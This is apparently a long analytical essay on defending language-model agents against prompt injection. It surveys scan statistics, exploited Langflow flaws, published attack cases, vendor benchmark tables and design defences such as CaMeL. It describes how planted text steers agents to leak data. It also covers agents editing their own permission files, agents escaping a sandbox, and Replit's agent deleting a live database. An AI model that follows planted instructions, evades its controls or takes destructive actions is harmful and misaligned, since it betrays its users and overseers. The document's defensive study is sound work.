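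Prompt injection accounted for 185 issues, or about 4%. The low share is unsurprising because most MCP servers contain no model and only answer calls from applications that do. Scanning a server can reveal instructions planted in a tool description, but it can't show whether a model in another application would follow instructions in an email. Even a perfect scan of every server would therefore find mostly conventional flaws.

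*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,899 servers. Practical DevSecOps, which compiles such surveys, reports that about 5.5% of those servers showed tool poisoning. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, describes the weaknesses it found as "mundane".

All scans of this kind produce false alarms. For TrendAI, Oliveira and Fiser used an AI agent to search about 19,000 repositories, and it flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second pass removed the obvious mistakes and left just over 15,000. The researchers took a random sample of 2,287, used another AI agent to narrow it to 438, and checked those by hand. Only 93 were exploitable, and about a quarter of these were SQL injection. Most of the rest let an attacker run code or reach forbidden files.

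From this sample they estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the 19,000 repositories are exploitable. The estimate is rough, partly because it applies a percentage of findings to a count of repositories. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the later survey, which used the same findings and covered about half as many servers but counted 2,259 as affected. Many of those 2,259 probably have a weakness that nobody could exploit in practice.

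AppSec Santa ran two scanners on 33 servers in April 2026 and judged only 6 of 27 alerts genuine, because the rules flagged ordinary tool descriptions as threats. The tool poisoning figure may be too high for the same reason.

Security companies' headline figures vary too much to be explained by differences between the servers they scanned. Securin says that 70% of the servers it scanned let attackers run system commands, and calls these flaws live and exploitable. TrendAI reported 476 command injection issues, which could affect at most 5% of the servers it scanned. Securin's figure, like BlueRock's for SSRF, is probably better read as the share of servers worth checking.

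Many of these companies sell protection against the flaws they count. TrendAI's survey ends by promoting the company's monitoring products, and OWASP (2026) announced its list alongside four new sponsors from the security industry. The numbers may still be right, but a company with a commercial interest in them has little reason to look for false alarms. Oliveira and Fiser's low figure is more credible because a higher one would have suited their employer.

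Scans also count an abandoned experiment the same as a server that thousands of people use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that low-value entries inflate the directories. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, avoided part of this problem by testing servers running on the internet, and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access. But 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed disappeared within three days, so some were probably short-lived tests.

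### Attacks that have happened

Most of these counts mix research demonstrations with real attacks. OWASP's round-up for early 2026, as Claw Times summarises it, includes a flaw in the agent-building tool Flowise that attackers had used to run code. It also includes GrafanaGhost, a way researchers had found to extract data from Grafana through indirect prompt injection. GrafanaGhost is not known to have harmed anyone's system.

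CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities includes a flaw only if it has a CVE number and the agency has evidence of real attacks. Companies often don't request a CVE number for a flaw in a service that runs only on their own servers, since customers have nothing to update. Microsoft got one for EchoLeak, but the published accounts of the Slack AI leak and the Actions flaw in ChatGPT don't include one. Hosted services are also missing from GitHub's advisories, which cover packages that people install. These records are therefore most likely to miss attacks on hosted assistants, where much of the prompt injection research has taken place.

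The clearest record of attacks on AI software concerns Langflow, an IBM product for assembling agents with little programming. CISA first listed one of its flaws on May 5, 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) explains that anyone who could reach a Langflow server could use its code-checking feature to run code on it without logging in. The official record gives missing authentication and code injection as the causes. The attacker sent the code directly to the server, so no model was involved. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw.

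In March 2026 CISA added another Langflow flaw with the same two causes to the catalogue, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017*. In August it added one that let strangers run code, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). By August 27 the catalogue contained six Langflow flaws.

That number comes from CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), which describes a seventh flaw that attackers were trying to exploit, although CISA had not listed it. The flaw let anyone read files on the server, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 internet addresses in less than two weeks. On September 1, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw that let strangers run code.

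Attackers have targeted other tools besides Langflow. In September CISA also listed exploited flaws in LiteLLM, which gives programs a single connection to many different models, and in two more general tools, Kestra and Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Servers like these attract attackers because they often store keys to paid AI services and company databases. An attacker who can steal those keys through a software flaw doesn't need to manipulate a model.

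KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) describes four more Langflow flaws that IBM disclosed in October. Two have a severity of 9.8 and require no account. Only one of the four, with a severity of 8.8, is exploited through a model. It let someone with an ordinary account get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit code containing operating-system commands. IBM fixed all four in version 1.13.0 and offered no other protection, so the update that adds the missing login checks also fixes the assistant flaw.

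## Does ordinary application security suffice?

A company that installs IBM's October update to Langflow doesn't have to think about the model. If most flaws were like this, companies could protect applications built around language models the way they protect any other web application.

Ordinary application security here means the measures that web developers used before language models became common. They include parameterised queries, output encoding, logins, access checks, lists of permitted addresses, sandboxes and accounts with narrow permissions. They exclude training a model to resist planted text and tracking which email influenced which tool call.

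### The argument for "yes"

The argument that these measures are enough has three premises:

1. A model only produces text, which does harm only if it reaches a sink, such as a database query, a web request, a page or an action.
2. A control at the sink works whatever the model writes.
3. The harm that these controls miss is small enough to accept.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (August 2023), CISA officials Lai and Spring came close to arguing that ordinary application security suffices. They wrote that "AI is a type of software system" and that AI engineers should start with existing security practices. They added that "AI-specific assurance issues" matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. They reasoned that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do so by breaking into the system it runs on, which attackers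 already know how to do.

Spring expressed the same view in the title of a talk for the 2026 VulnCon conference, "AI Systems Are Software Systems". MITRE cites both the article and the talk in its list of AI weaknesses.

Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, apply the same reasoning to testing. They accept that AI differs from other software, but find the differences "none so large as to warrant a drastically different approach." They argue that ordinary software is unpredictable too, in reply to people who think AI is unusually so. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s because of a race condition, a type of flaw that appears irregularly and is hard to reproduce. The flaw in SearchLeak's display was also a race condition.

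This comparison is fair for testing but less so for repair, because a developer who finds a race condition can remove it. Spring and Bawa also appeal to Rice's theorem, which they take to mean that nobody can prove interesting properties of programs in general. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but an engineer can still prove something about a particular one. A parameterised query makes that fairly easy, whereas nobody can yet prove how a large language model will respond to every possible email.

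Julie Davila, who leads product security at GitLab, offers some practical evidence for the argument. According to *SEC536*, a page from the security training company SANS, her team found two critical flaws in GitLab's agent platform that allowed remote code execution, one of them after the product's general release. Prompt injection caused neither flaw, and Davila says the most serious vulnerabilities are in the code that connects models, tools and stored credentials.

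Several academic groups also want to apply old security principles to agents. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends principles that have guided security engineers for five decades, such as least privilege and complete mediation (checking every request). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the program around it to the operating system that controls what the user may do. Modern operating systems check requests from a user's programs instead of relying on the user's good behaviour.

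None of these writers claims that ordinary measures are enough by themselves. Lai and Spring acknowledge that AI-specific issues remain after engineers apply standard practices, and Pirch and colleagues conclude that some things agents do "remain insecure by design". The three premises therefore amount to a stronger claim than any of these writers defends, but many companies act as if it were true when they make their existing security team responsible for an agent and change nothing else.

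### What CISA recommends now

In May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies want organisations to handle AI security "within established cyber security frameworks" rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as other computer systems.

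They also write that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and that existing lists of threats may miss attacks unique to agents. They recommend some measures outside ordinary application security, including filters for prompt injection, training against simulated attacks, and a second agent that checks new tasks against company policy. In its own announcement, CISA (2026) wrote that agents' autonomy and connections to other systems "introduce new cybersecurity risks".

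The two positions are compatible because a company can make its existing security team responsible for an agent and still need controls that the team has never used. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that AI-specific measures should "complement, not replace" established practices.

### Harm without a sink

David C gives an example in which nothing dangerous reaches a database, a browser or a network. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The model does so, and the candidate gets an interview that should have gone to someone else. The planted job advertisement did harm in the same way when it made Pedro and colleagues' chatbot tell users there were no jobs.

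A defender of the argument could count the recruiter's decision as a sink and put a person in charge of it. Suppose 200 people apply, the model picks ten, and the recruiter reads only those ten CVs. The recruiter will probably notice an unqualified candidate among the ten, but won't see a candidate the model wrongly left out. Reading all 200 CVs would catch that mistake, but then there would be no reason to use the model.

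Ordinary input cleaning would help a little. Before passing the CV to the model, the program could discard any text that a human reader couldn't see. This would stop the hidden instruction, but not visible wording that happens to sway the model.

A summary can remove a reason for doubt that the original page gave readers. The defender could also point out that software has always displayed false statements, and that nobody calls fake reviews on a shopping site an injection flaw. But someone who reads a review knows that a stranger wrote it, while a summary presents the stranger's claim in the assistant's own words and may not cite the stranger, as happened with Slack AI. Links to the sources can restore some of the reason for doubt if the program supplies them and people open them.

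Bad advice can also do harm without an attacker. An assistant uses no tool and exceeds no permission when it misreads a contract and tells an employee that the company may cancel it. The agencies' recommendation to check critical facts against several sources is sensible, but it is not a control at a sink.

The premise is true of SQL injection, cross-site scripting and SSRF, because the definition of each includes a sink, but it is false for any application whose main product is something people read and rely on.

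### When the dangerous action is the job

A control at a sink works best when harmless and harmful values look different. A surname never needs to run as SQL, and a customer's website should never lead to the payroll system. But a harmful email can look like a harmless one. Suppose the office assistant answers customers' emails, and one from Jones contains planted text asking for O'Reilly's prices. The assistant's reply goes to a genuine customer from the correct account and contains a table of prices, like many other replies. Allowing the assistant to write only to people who have written to it would not help, because the attacker is the person who wrote.

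*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the underlying difficulty a semantic gap. A company may have the rule "do not share sensitive data", but the program that sends the email has only an address and some text. Whether a price is sensitive depends on who receives it and why. Operating systems have a milder form of the same problem. They can control which files a browser writes to, but only the browser can determine which website should receive which cookie.

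Lai and Spring's own example has the same difficulty. An altered image can make a self-driving car misread the road, and the car then carries out a valid steering command. They describe such inputs as "practically different from standard input validation".

The usual reply is to put the control earlier. While the assistant answers Jones, the program could let it open only Jones's record, so it has none of O'Reilly's prices to reveal. Ordinary code can enforce this restriction, which follows the rule David C recommends, taken from Willison and Bista's discussion. The restriction protects secrets well, but the assistant could still promise Jones a discount that the company doesn't offer, and nothing in Jones's record would reveal the mistake. To prevent that, the company would need a person to approve replies that mention prices, or a program that fills in the prices itself.

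Even a suitable control must cover every route an attacker could use. The coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but mistakenly exempted one used for testing network connections. Planted text could make the agent leak keys through that command. Another coding agent, Amp, could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without asking. Requiring approval for the exempted command and preventing Amp from changing its own settings are both ordinary repairs.

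Pirch and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested four popular agents that run on users' computers. One was OpenClaw, which had collected more than 100 CVE entries in about six months. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, whereas an operating system keeps such checks where an ordinary program can't tamper with them.

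Agents can also install "skills", which are written instructions for doing a task. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the rest of the conversation. A company that reviews a skill before installing it therefore learns less about what will happen than it would from reviewing a program.

Some people expect the controls to fail as models improve, because a capable agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox. The main example is the agents at OpenAI that escaped through a package service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that the sandbox was incomplete, because the service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf and let separate runs communicate. This is correct, but someone could say the same after any escape. The controls must also meet a higher standard if they have to withstand a program that searches for gaps as well as one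 that finds them by accident.

The premise therefore holds for a correct control at a sink where a rule can tell good values from bad ones. With enough care, developers can fix missing controls, but they cannot write a rule that recognises an unwanted email by its format.

### How much risk is left

The harm from attacks that get past the controls depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a company receives 40 emails a year with planted text, and its assistant acts on one in eight, roughly the rate at which adapted attacks worked on OpenAI's improved model. Five attacks then succeed each year. If the assistant only writes summaries, and each false one wastes $50 worth of work, the company loses $250. If the assistant can also refund customers up to $2,000 without asking, the same five attacks could cost $10,000, even though the model is no easier to fool.

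The company could lower the refund limit to $20, which would cap the loss at $100, but most customers who want a refund would then have to wait for a person. People also tend to remove limits that get in their way. One attack on the coding assistant Cursor, which used a planted Jira ticket to steal credentials, worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira tools or let the agent run without confirmation. One of the principles Zhang and colleagues want developers to adopt is "psychological acceptability", which means that a control must be easy enough for people to tolerate.

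David C replies that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The six agencies go further and tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest that a company consider abolishing a low-value repetitive process before building an agent to do it.

This is good advice, but it preserves the premise by excluding the applications for which the premise is false. Many people have not followed the advice. Seven months after the agencies published their guidance, anyone who paid OpenAI $20 a month could use agents that could send email and make purchases.

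Another reply is that companies already accept this kind of risk from their employees, who also fall for persuasive emails. Steve Wilson of OWASP, also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, thinks the comparison should change how companies defend themselves. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he says protecting agents is "far more like defending the humans inside an organization" than like securing traditional software. An unnamed speaker quoted by SANS argues that an agent with tools and permission to act "stops being software" and becomes a privileged actor.

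Ordinary security already includes controls for staff who make mistakes, such as spending limits, second signatures and audits, and companies can apply these to an assistant too. But a company with 500 employees can expect most of them to ignore a given phishing email, and one of them may warn the others. If all 500 use the same assistant, text that fools one copy will probably fool many more, and no copy will alert the rest. A limit that works for each employee separately may therefore be too high for all the copies together.

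*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) leaves open when engineers should treat a model as a program and when as a person prone to mistakes. Whether ordinary application security suffices depends more on the size of the possible loss than on that choice. Ordinary controls are enough for an assistant that summarises public documents in plain text, provided that people check anything important. They are not enough for one that reads strangers' email, opens confidential files and writes to outsiders unsupervised, unless its owner can accept the harm it would do if fooled.

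### Ten cases, judged afterwards

The table lists ten cases and, for each, one ordinary control that would have stopped it as published. The last column covers a scenario in which the control was in place but an attacker still fooled the model.

| Case | Ordinary control that would have stopped it | Known at the time? | What a fooled model could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's code-running functions, 2023 | Run the code in a container without secrets or network access | Yes | Give a false answer |
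| Copilot Studio, 2024 | Check the address again after each redirect | Yes | Repeat false text from a public page |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Remove links to unlisted sites | Yes | Give a false answer |
| Poisoned tool that redirected email, 2025 | Take the recipient from the user's request, not from the model | In principle | Change what the email said |
| Langflow's code-checking feature, 2025 | Require a login | Yes | Misuse any tool connected to it |
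| EchoLeak, 2025 | Filter links and images after converting the markdown | Yes | Leak data by another route, as ReLeak later did |
| Supabase demonstration, 2025 | Use the support role's database account | Yes | Copy one customer's ticket into another's |
| Replit's deleted database, 2025 | Keep the live database out of the agent's reach | Yes | Delete the development copy |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Sanitise each piece of the answer before displaying it | Yes | Leak data by another route |
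| CoSnitch, 2026 | Make the user confirm a request that came from a link | Yes | Send private data to any site after reading planted text elsewhere |

Ordinary controls would have stopped all ten cases, and in nine of them developers already used the control elsewhere. The exception is the poisoned email tool. Developers knew not to take important values from an untrusted source, but checking the recipient works only if the user has named one, and an assistant often has to look up the address itself. The table omits the Binance theft because nobody has established how the attackers misused the company's AI tool.

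The last column is less encouraging, because in seven of the ten cases a fooled model could still have leaked, changed or deleted something. In the other three, which involved LangChain, Slack AI and Copilot Studio, it could only have misled its reader.

Hindsight makes the ten out of ten look better than it is. It is easy to choose the right control after a researcher has shown where the attack got through. Before that, a developer has to protect every possible route. Suppose data can leave an assistant in 20 ways, and the developer has a 95% chance of closing each one properly. If the chances are independent, the probability of closing all 20 is

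0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so nearly two such assistants in three would have at least one gap. An attacker needs only one, and a table made afterwards would list a well-known control next to it.

Developers may also have had no reason to apply a control they knew about. Bing's ability to fetch images from any address was a useful feature, and a reviewer who examined Bing on its own could reasonably have left it alone. It became a way to leak private text once Copilot's page allowed images from Bing and a model could write that text into the image addresses. Varonis argues that SearchLeak's two classic bugs would not have been exploitable in the same way without the AI step.

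The way cases are selected also biases the evidence towards ordinary controls. Researchers publish a vulnerability when they can identify a component that failed, and a CVE record requires a product to fix. When a model recommends the wrong candidate with no visible sign of failure, there is no such component or product, so a table of published cases can't show whether harm requires a sink.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analysed 11 attacks in a similar way and reached a more cautious conclusion. By its count, six broke the principle of least privilege, but all 11 broke the principle of secure information flow, under which private data must not reach people who aren't entitled to it. Most web applications check who may open a file but do much less to track where its contents go afterwards. For several attacks, the paper says its proposed defences are incomplete or remain open research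 problems. Its sample is also narrow, because ten of the 11 attacks come from Johann Rehberger, who specialises in prompt injection and whose blog is listed among the authors' affiliations.

The opposite strategy is to fix the model. A model that took instructions only from its user and its developer would have prevented four of the ten cases: Slack AI, the poisoned email tool, EchoLeak and the Supabase demonstration. The attacks on Copilot Studio and Langflow did not involve fooling a model, and nobody planted text for Replit's agent to read. In the LangChain, SearchLeak and CoSnitch cases, the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own request, so this model would still have carried it out.

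## Controls on the model's behaviour and on the flow of data

No model on the market yet reliably follows instructions only from its user and developer. Developers try to improve this with training and filters. Some also design the application so that the model can do little harm if it follows anyone else's instructions.

### Training, marking and classifying

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* how to train a model to rank instructions by source. They put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. They built example conversations in which lower-ranked text contained a conflicting instruction, and trained the model to answer as if that instruction were not there. For the office assistant, an example might be an email containing O'Reilly's complaint about a delivery and a planted request for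 confidential files. The right answer is an ordinary summary of the complaint.

The researchers taught the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. That rule is easy to train but too strict for an agent that has to follow a manual it has just looked up.

Marking changes the text the model receives without changing the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), whose work at Microsoft David C cites, tested several kinds of mark. The simplest puts a delimiter before and after the untrusted text. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can imitate it, so another version marks the text throughout by replacing every space with an unusual character. In their experiments, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%, but the attacks were not designed to defeat the marks.

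A classifier, often a small model, can inspect what goes into the main model or what comes out. Anthropic's products do both. Its "probes" check tool results before the model acts on them, and a setting called auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

Anthropic points out that an attack must get past both layers. That is harder than getting past one, but some attacks look ordinary at both. EchoLeak's email evaded Microsoft's classifier by reading like a request to a colleague. If Jones's email asks for O'Reilly's prices in the same style, the assistant's reply will also look like an ordinary email to a customer.

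False alarms limit how sensitive a classifier can be. Suppose the company receives 100,000 emails a year, 40 of them with planted text, and its classifier catches 95% of those 40 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 38 attacks, misses two and holds up about 1,000 harmless emails. About one flagged email in 27 is an attack, so reviewers will soon expect each one to be harmless.

David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword a request in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

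### What the test results measure

AI companies publish system cards, which report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Some cards now include attack success rates for prompt injection, but a rate means little without the number of attempts and the kind of attacker.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once:

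| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, whereas the other companies' public services may have had some.

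These attacks came from a fixed collection. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which it trained on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models. For a separate test of browsing, Anthropic used attacks that had first been developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1's results were much less uniform:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with added safeguards | Scenarios breached, without and with added safeguards |
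|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.3%, then 2.1% | 31, then 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.9%, then 12.8% | 38, then 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% in both cases | 2 of 14 in both cases |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.6%, then 0% | 10, then 0 of 110 |

The first three tests used probes as the added safeguard, and the browsing test used auto mode. Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. They reduced the number of compromised scenarios by only two, because an attacker who can try 200 times can get through even with a low success rate.

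Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically powerful. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with every attempt. That is a reason not to read 56.9% as a forecast, but the test still shows that such an attacker can find a way into almost every scenario.

Zero breaches in 110 browsing scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, at 95% confidence, even if the attacks were a random sample of what the product will face. They were not a random sample, since nobody had developed them to defeat auto mode.

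Earlier results in which no attack succeeded have not held up in later tests. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's card of February 2026, reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts. Seven months later, the stronger Shade attack breached at least 36 of 40 coding scenarios on every newer Claude model in tests without probes. The tests differ, so this does not mean that the models got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a warning about its own alignment tests that also applies here: an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

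OpenAI has found that its models resist attacks by users far better than attacks through planted text. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which use planted text. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks.

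Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for the office assistant, because the employees who use it have little reason to attack it and the email it reads can come from anyone.

OpenAI's percentages are averages over attempts in its own test environments, so they can't be compared with Gray Swan's to rank the companies. The tests also keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to show further progress. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing against one another.

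Published defences deserve similar caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences and found that attackers who adapted to each one defeated most of them.

### When one safeguard weakens another

A separate classifier in Fable 5.1 explains the coding results. It flags requests related to cyberattacks, which the product then passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

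In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and Anthropic traced every successful attack to that model. Attacks must therefore have succeeded in roughly nine in ten of the requests it handled. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked.

This suggests that a filter meant to prevent misuse made the product easier to hijack. But the flagged requests were not a random sample. They may have been the more effective attacks, in which case some would have worked on Fable 5.1 too. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the two models resisted attacks about equally well. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

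A company that reads only about the newest model's resistance could therefore misjudge the product it is buying. It needs test results for the whole product, including the filters and fallback models its staff will use.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

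If a control fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Reducing the failure rate to 0.1% lowers the chance after 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker can get back to 63% with 1,000 attempts.

Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, an attacker would have been practically certain to succeed within 200. The actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages would fit 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later tests. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others.

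The published rate is an average, so a company cannot tell from it whether its own assistant would resist an attacker indefinitely or give way on the second email.

An attacker can also make many attempts while sending each company only one email. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If it works on 1% of the assistants that read it, it will compromise ten on average. If all the companies use the same product in the same way, it may instead compromise nearly all of them or none.

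Monitoring can reduce the number of attempts. David C recommends logging the model's input, output and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and failed calls may reveal the early versions. This works when the attacker practises on the company's own assistant, but someone who can buy the same product may practise in private and leave nothing in the company's logs.

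### Taking away one ability

David C wants designers to concentrate on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", which are rules in ordinary code that give the same answer every time. The simplest rule removes an ability the attack needs.

An attacker can steal data by planting text only if the application combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison named the lethal trifecta in June 2025. An assistant that reads strangers' email and searches confidential files is safe from this kind of theft if it has no way to send anything out. ReLeak and SalesBleed showed that this condition is hard to meet.

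Meta turned a similar idea into a rule for its developers in *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check on them. Meta modelled the rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Chromium's rule restricts how code may combine untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe programming language and high privileges.

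Under this rule, the office assistant can answer the question about complaining customers because it only has to read the emails and the sales figures. Its display must not load outside images, because the browser's requests for them would restore the third property. If the employee then asks the assistant to email the customers, the program can either start a new session without the old text or show the employee each message for approval.

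Meta's rule covers more than data theft, since it also counts an agent's power to make changes. But Willison (2025) objected that an agent with this power can do damage if it takes in untrustworthy input, even without any private data. For example, if an agent reads public comments and edits a company's website, text planted in a comment could make it publish a false recall notice.

The rule would also have permitted Replit's agent, because the agent had only two of the three properties. It could access sensitive data and delete it, but nobody had planted text for it to read. This kind of rule therefore does not protect against a model's own mistakes.

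The rule needs a strict definition of "session", because an assistant with long-term memory can carry planted text from one session into the next, as the memory flaw reported with CoSnitch showed. A developer who applies the rule must either clear the memory or treat everything in it as untrustworthy.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

An agent can sometimes keep all three abilities if code limits how they affect one another. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent on this principle:

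| Pattern | How the office assistant would use it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Discussing the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all its tool calls before it reads any email | Changing course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model run reads each email and returns only "complaint" or "no complaint" | Comparing details between emails |
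| Dual model | One model has tools but reads no email; the other reads email but has no tools | Choosing actions in response to an email |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and a model without tools | Steps nobody could foresee |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's request before the model words the answer | Tailoring the answer to the exact question |

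The fixed database query is an example of an action selector if the program shows the total directly to the employee. The separate browsing agent is a form of the dual model.

The map-reduce pattern limits how much one malicious input can affect a result. Suppose 50 customers send emails in a month, and one email contains text designed to make the assistant report no complaints. If one model reads all 50 emails together, that text could change the whole count of complaints. If a separate run checks each email and ordinary code adds up the results, the text can change the total by at most one.

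If an application fixes its plan before the model reads untrusted text, that text can't change which steps are taken or their order. Suppose the plan is to read an email and send a summary to the finance director. Instructions planted in the email can't add a payment or change the recipient, but they can change what the summary says. If a later step uses a value from the email, such as an address, they can change that value too.

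### CaMeL and one request

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe CaMeL, a system they built for that last problem. It separates planning from reading and tracks where every value came from. David C calls this work, from Google and ETH Zurich, one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design.

Suppose an employee types: "Send O'Reilly last month's sales total. The address for statements is in O'Reilly's latest email." A simplified program for this would be:

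```
email   = latest_email(customer)
address = read_address(email)
total   = monthly_total(customer, last_month)
send(address, total)
```

CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A model that I/O restrictions keep away from all email and records, the planner, receives the employee's request and a description of the tools. It writes the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with the people who may read it.
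3. Another model reads the email and must return a single address. It has no tools. Planted text could make it return the wrong address, but could not add a step to the program. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email.
4. The interpreter gets the total from the sales database. The company's policy allows staff and the contact on O'Reilly's customer record to see it, so the label lists them as permitted readers.
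5. Before sending, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is a permitted reader of the total. If planted text has substituted an attacker's address, the check fails. CaMeL stops and can ask the employee what to do.

The planner never receives the email, the address or the total. Its program refers to them only by name, so the text in them cannot influence the plan.

The check on the last line matters as much as the separation, because without it the program would run as planned and send the total to the attacker. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities. Hardy used that term for references that carry permission, but CaMeL's labels mainly record sources and permitted readers.

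The same check will stop a harmless request if O'Reilly has just set up a new mailbox for statements, and the employee then has to approve the address. This is a better approval request than most because it can show the unfamiliar address and the email it came from. But if a company's policies are too strict, employees will see many such requests and stop reading them.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and team chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each request slower and more expensive.

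A control that reduces an agent's performance only slightly on average can still reduce it greatly on particular tasks. An ordinary agent can easily handle "Do what O'Reilly asks in the latest email", but the planner can't choose the steps without knowing what O'Reilly wants. The developer could let the model that reads the email pick from a short list of actions, such as resending an invoice or changing a delivery date. For anything not on the list, the employee would have to read the email and make the request.

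Someone also has to write the policies. A company may already record who can open O'Reilly's file, but probably not who may receive each figure in it. The proof of security assumes that these policies are right and that the interpreter enforces them correctly, but the interpreter can have bugs like any other software.

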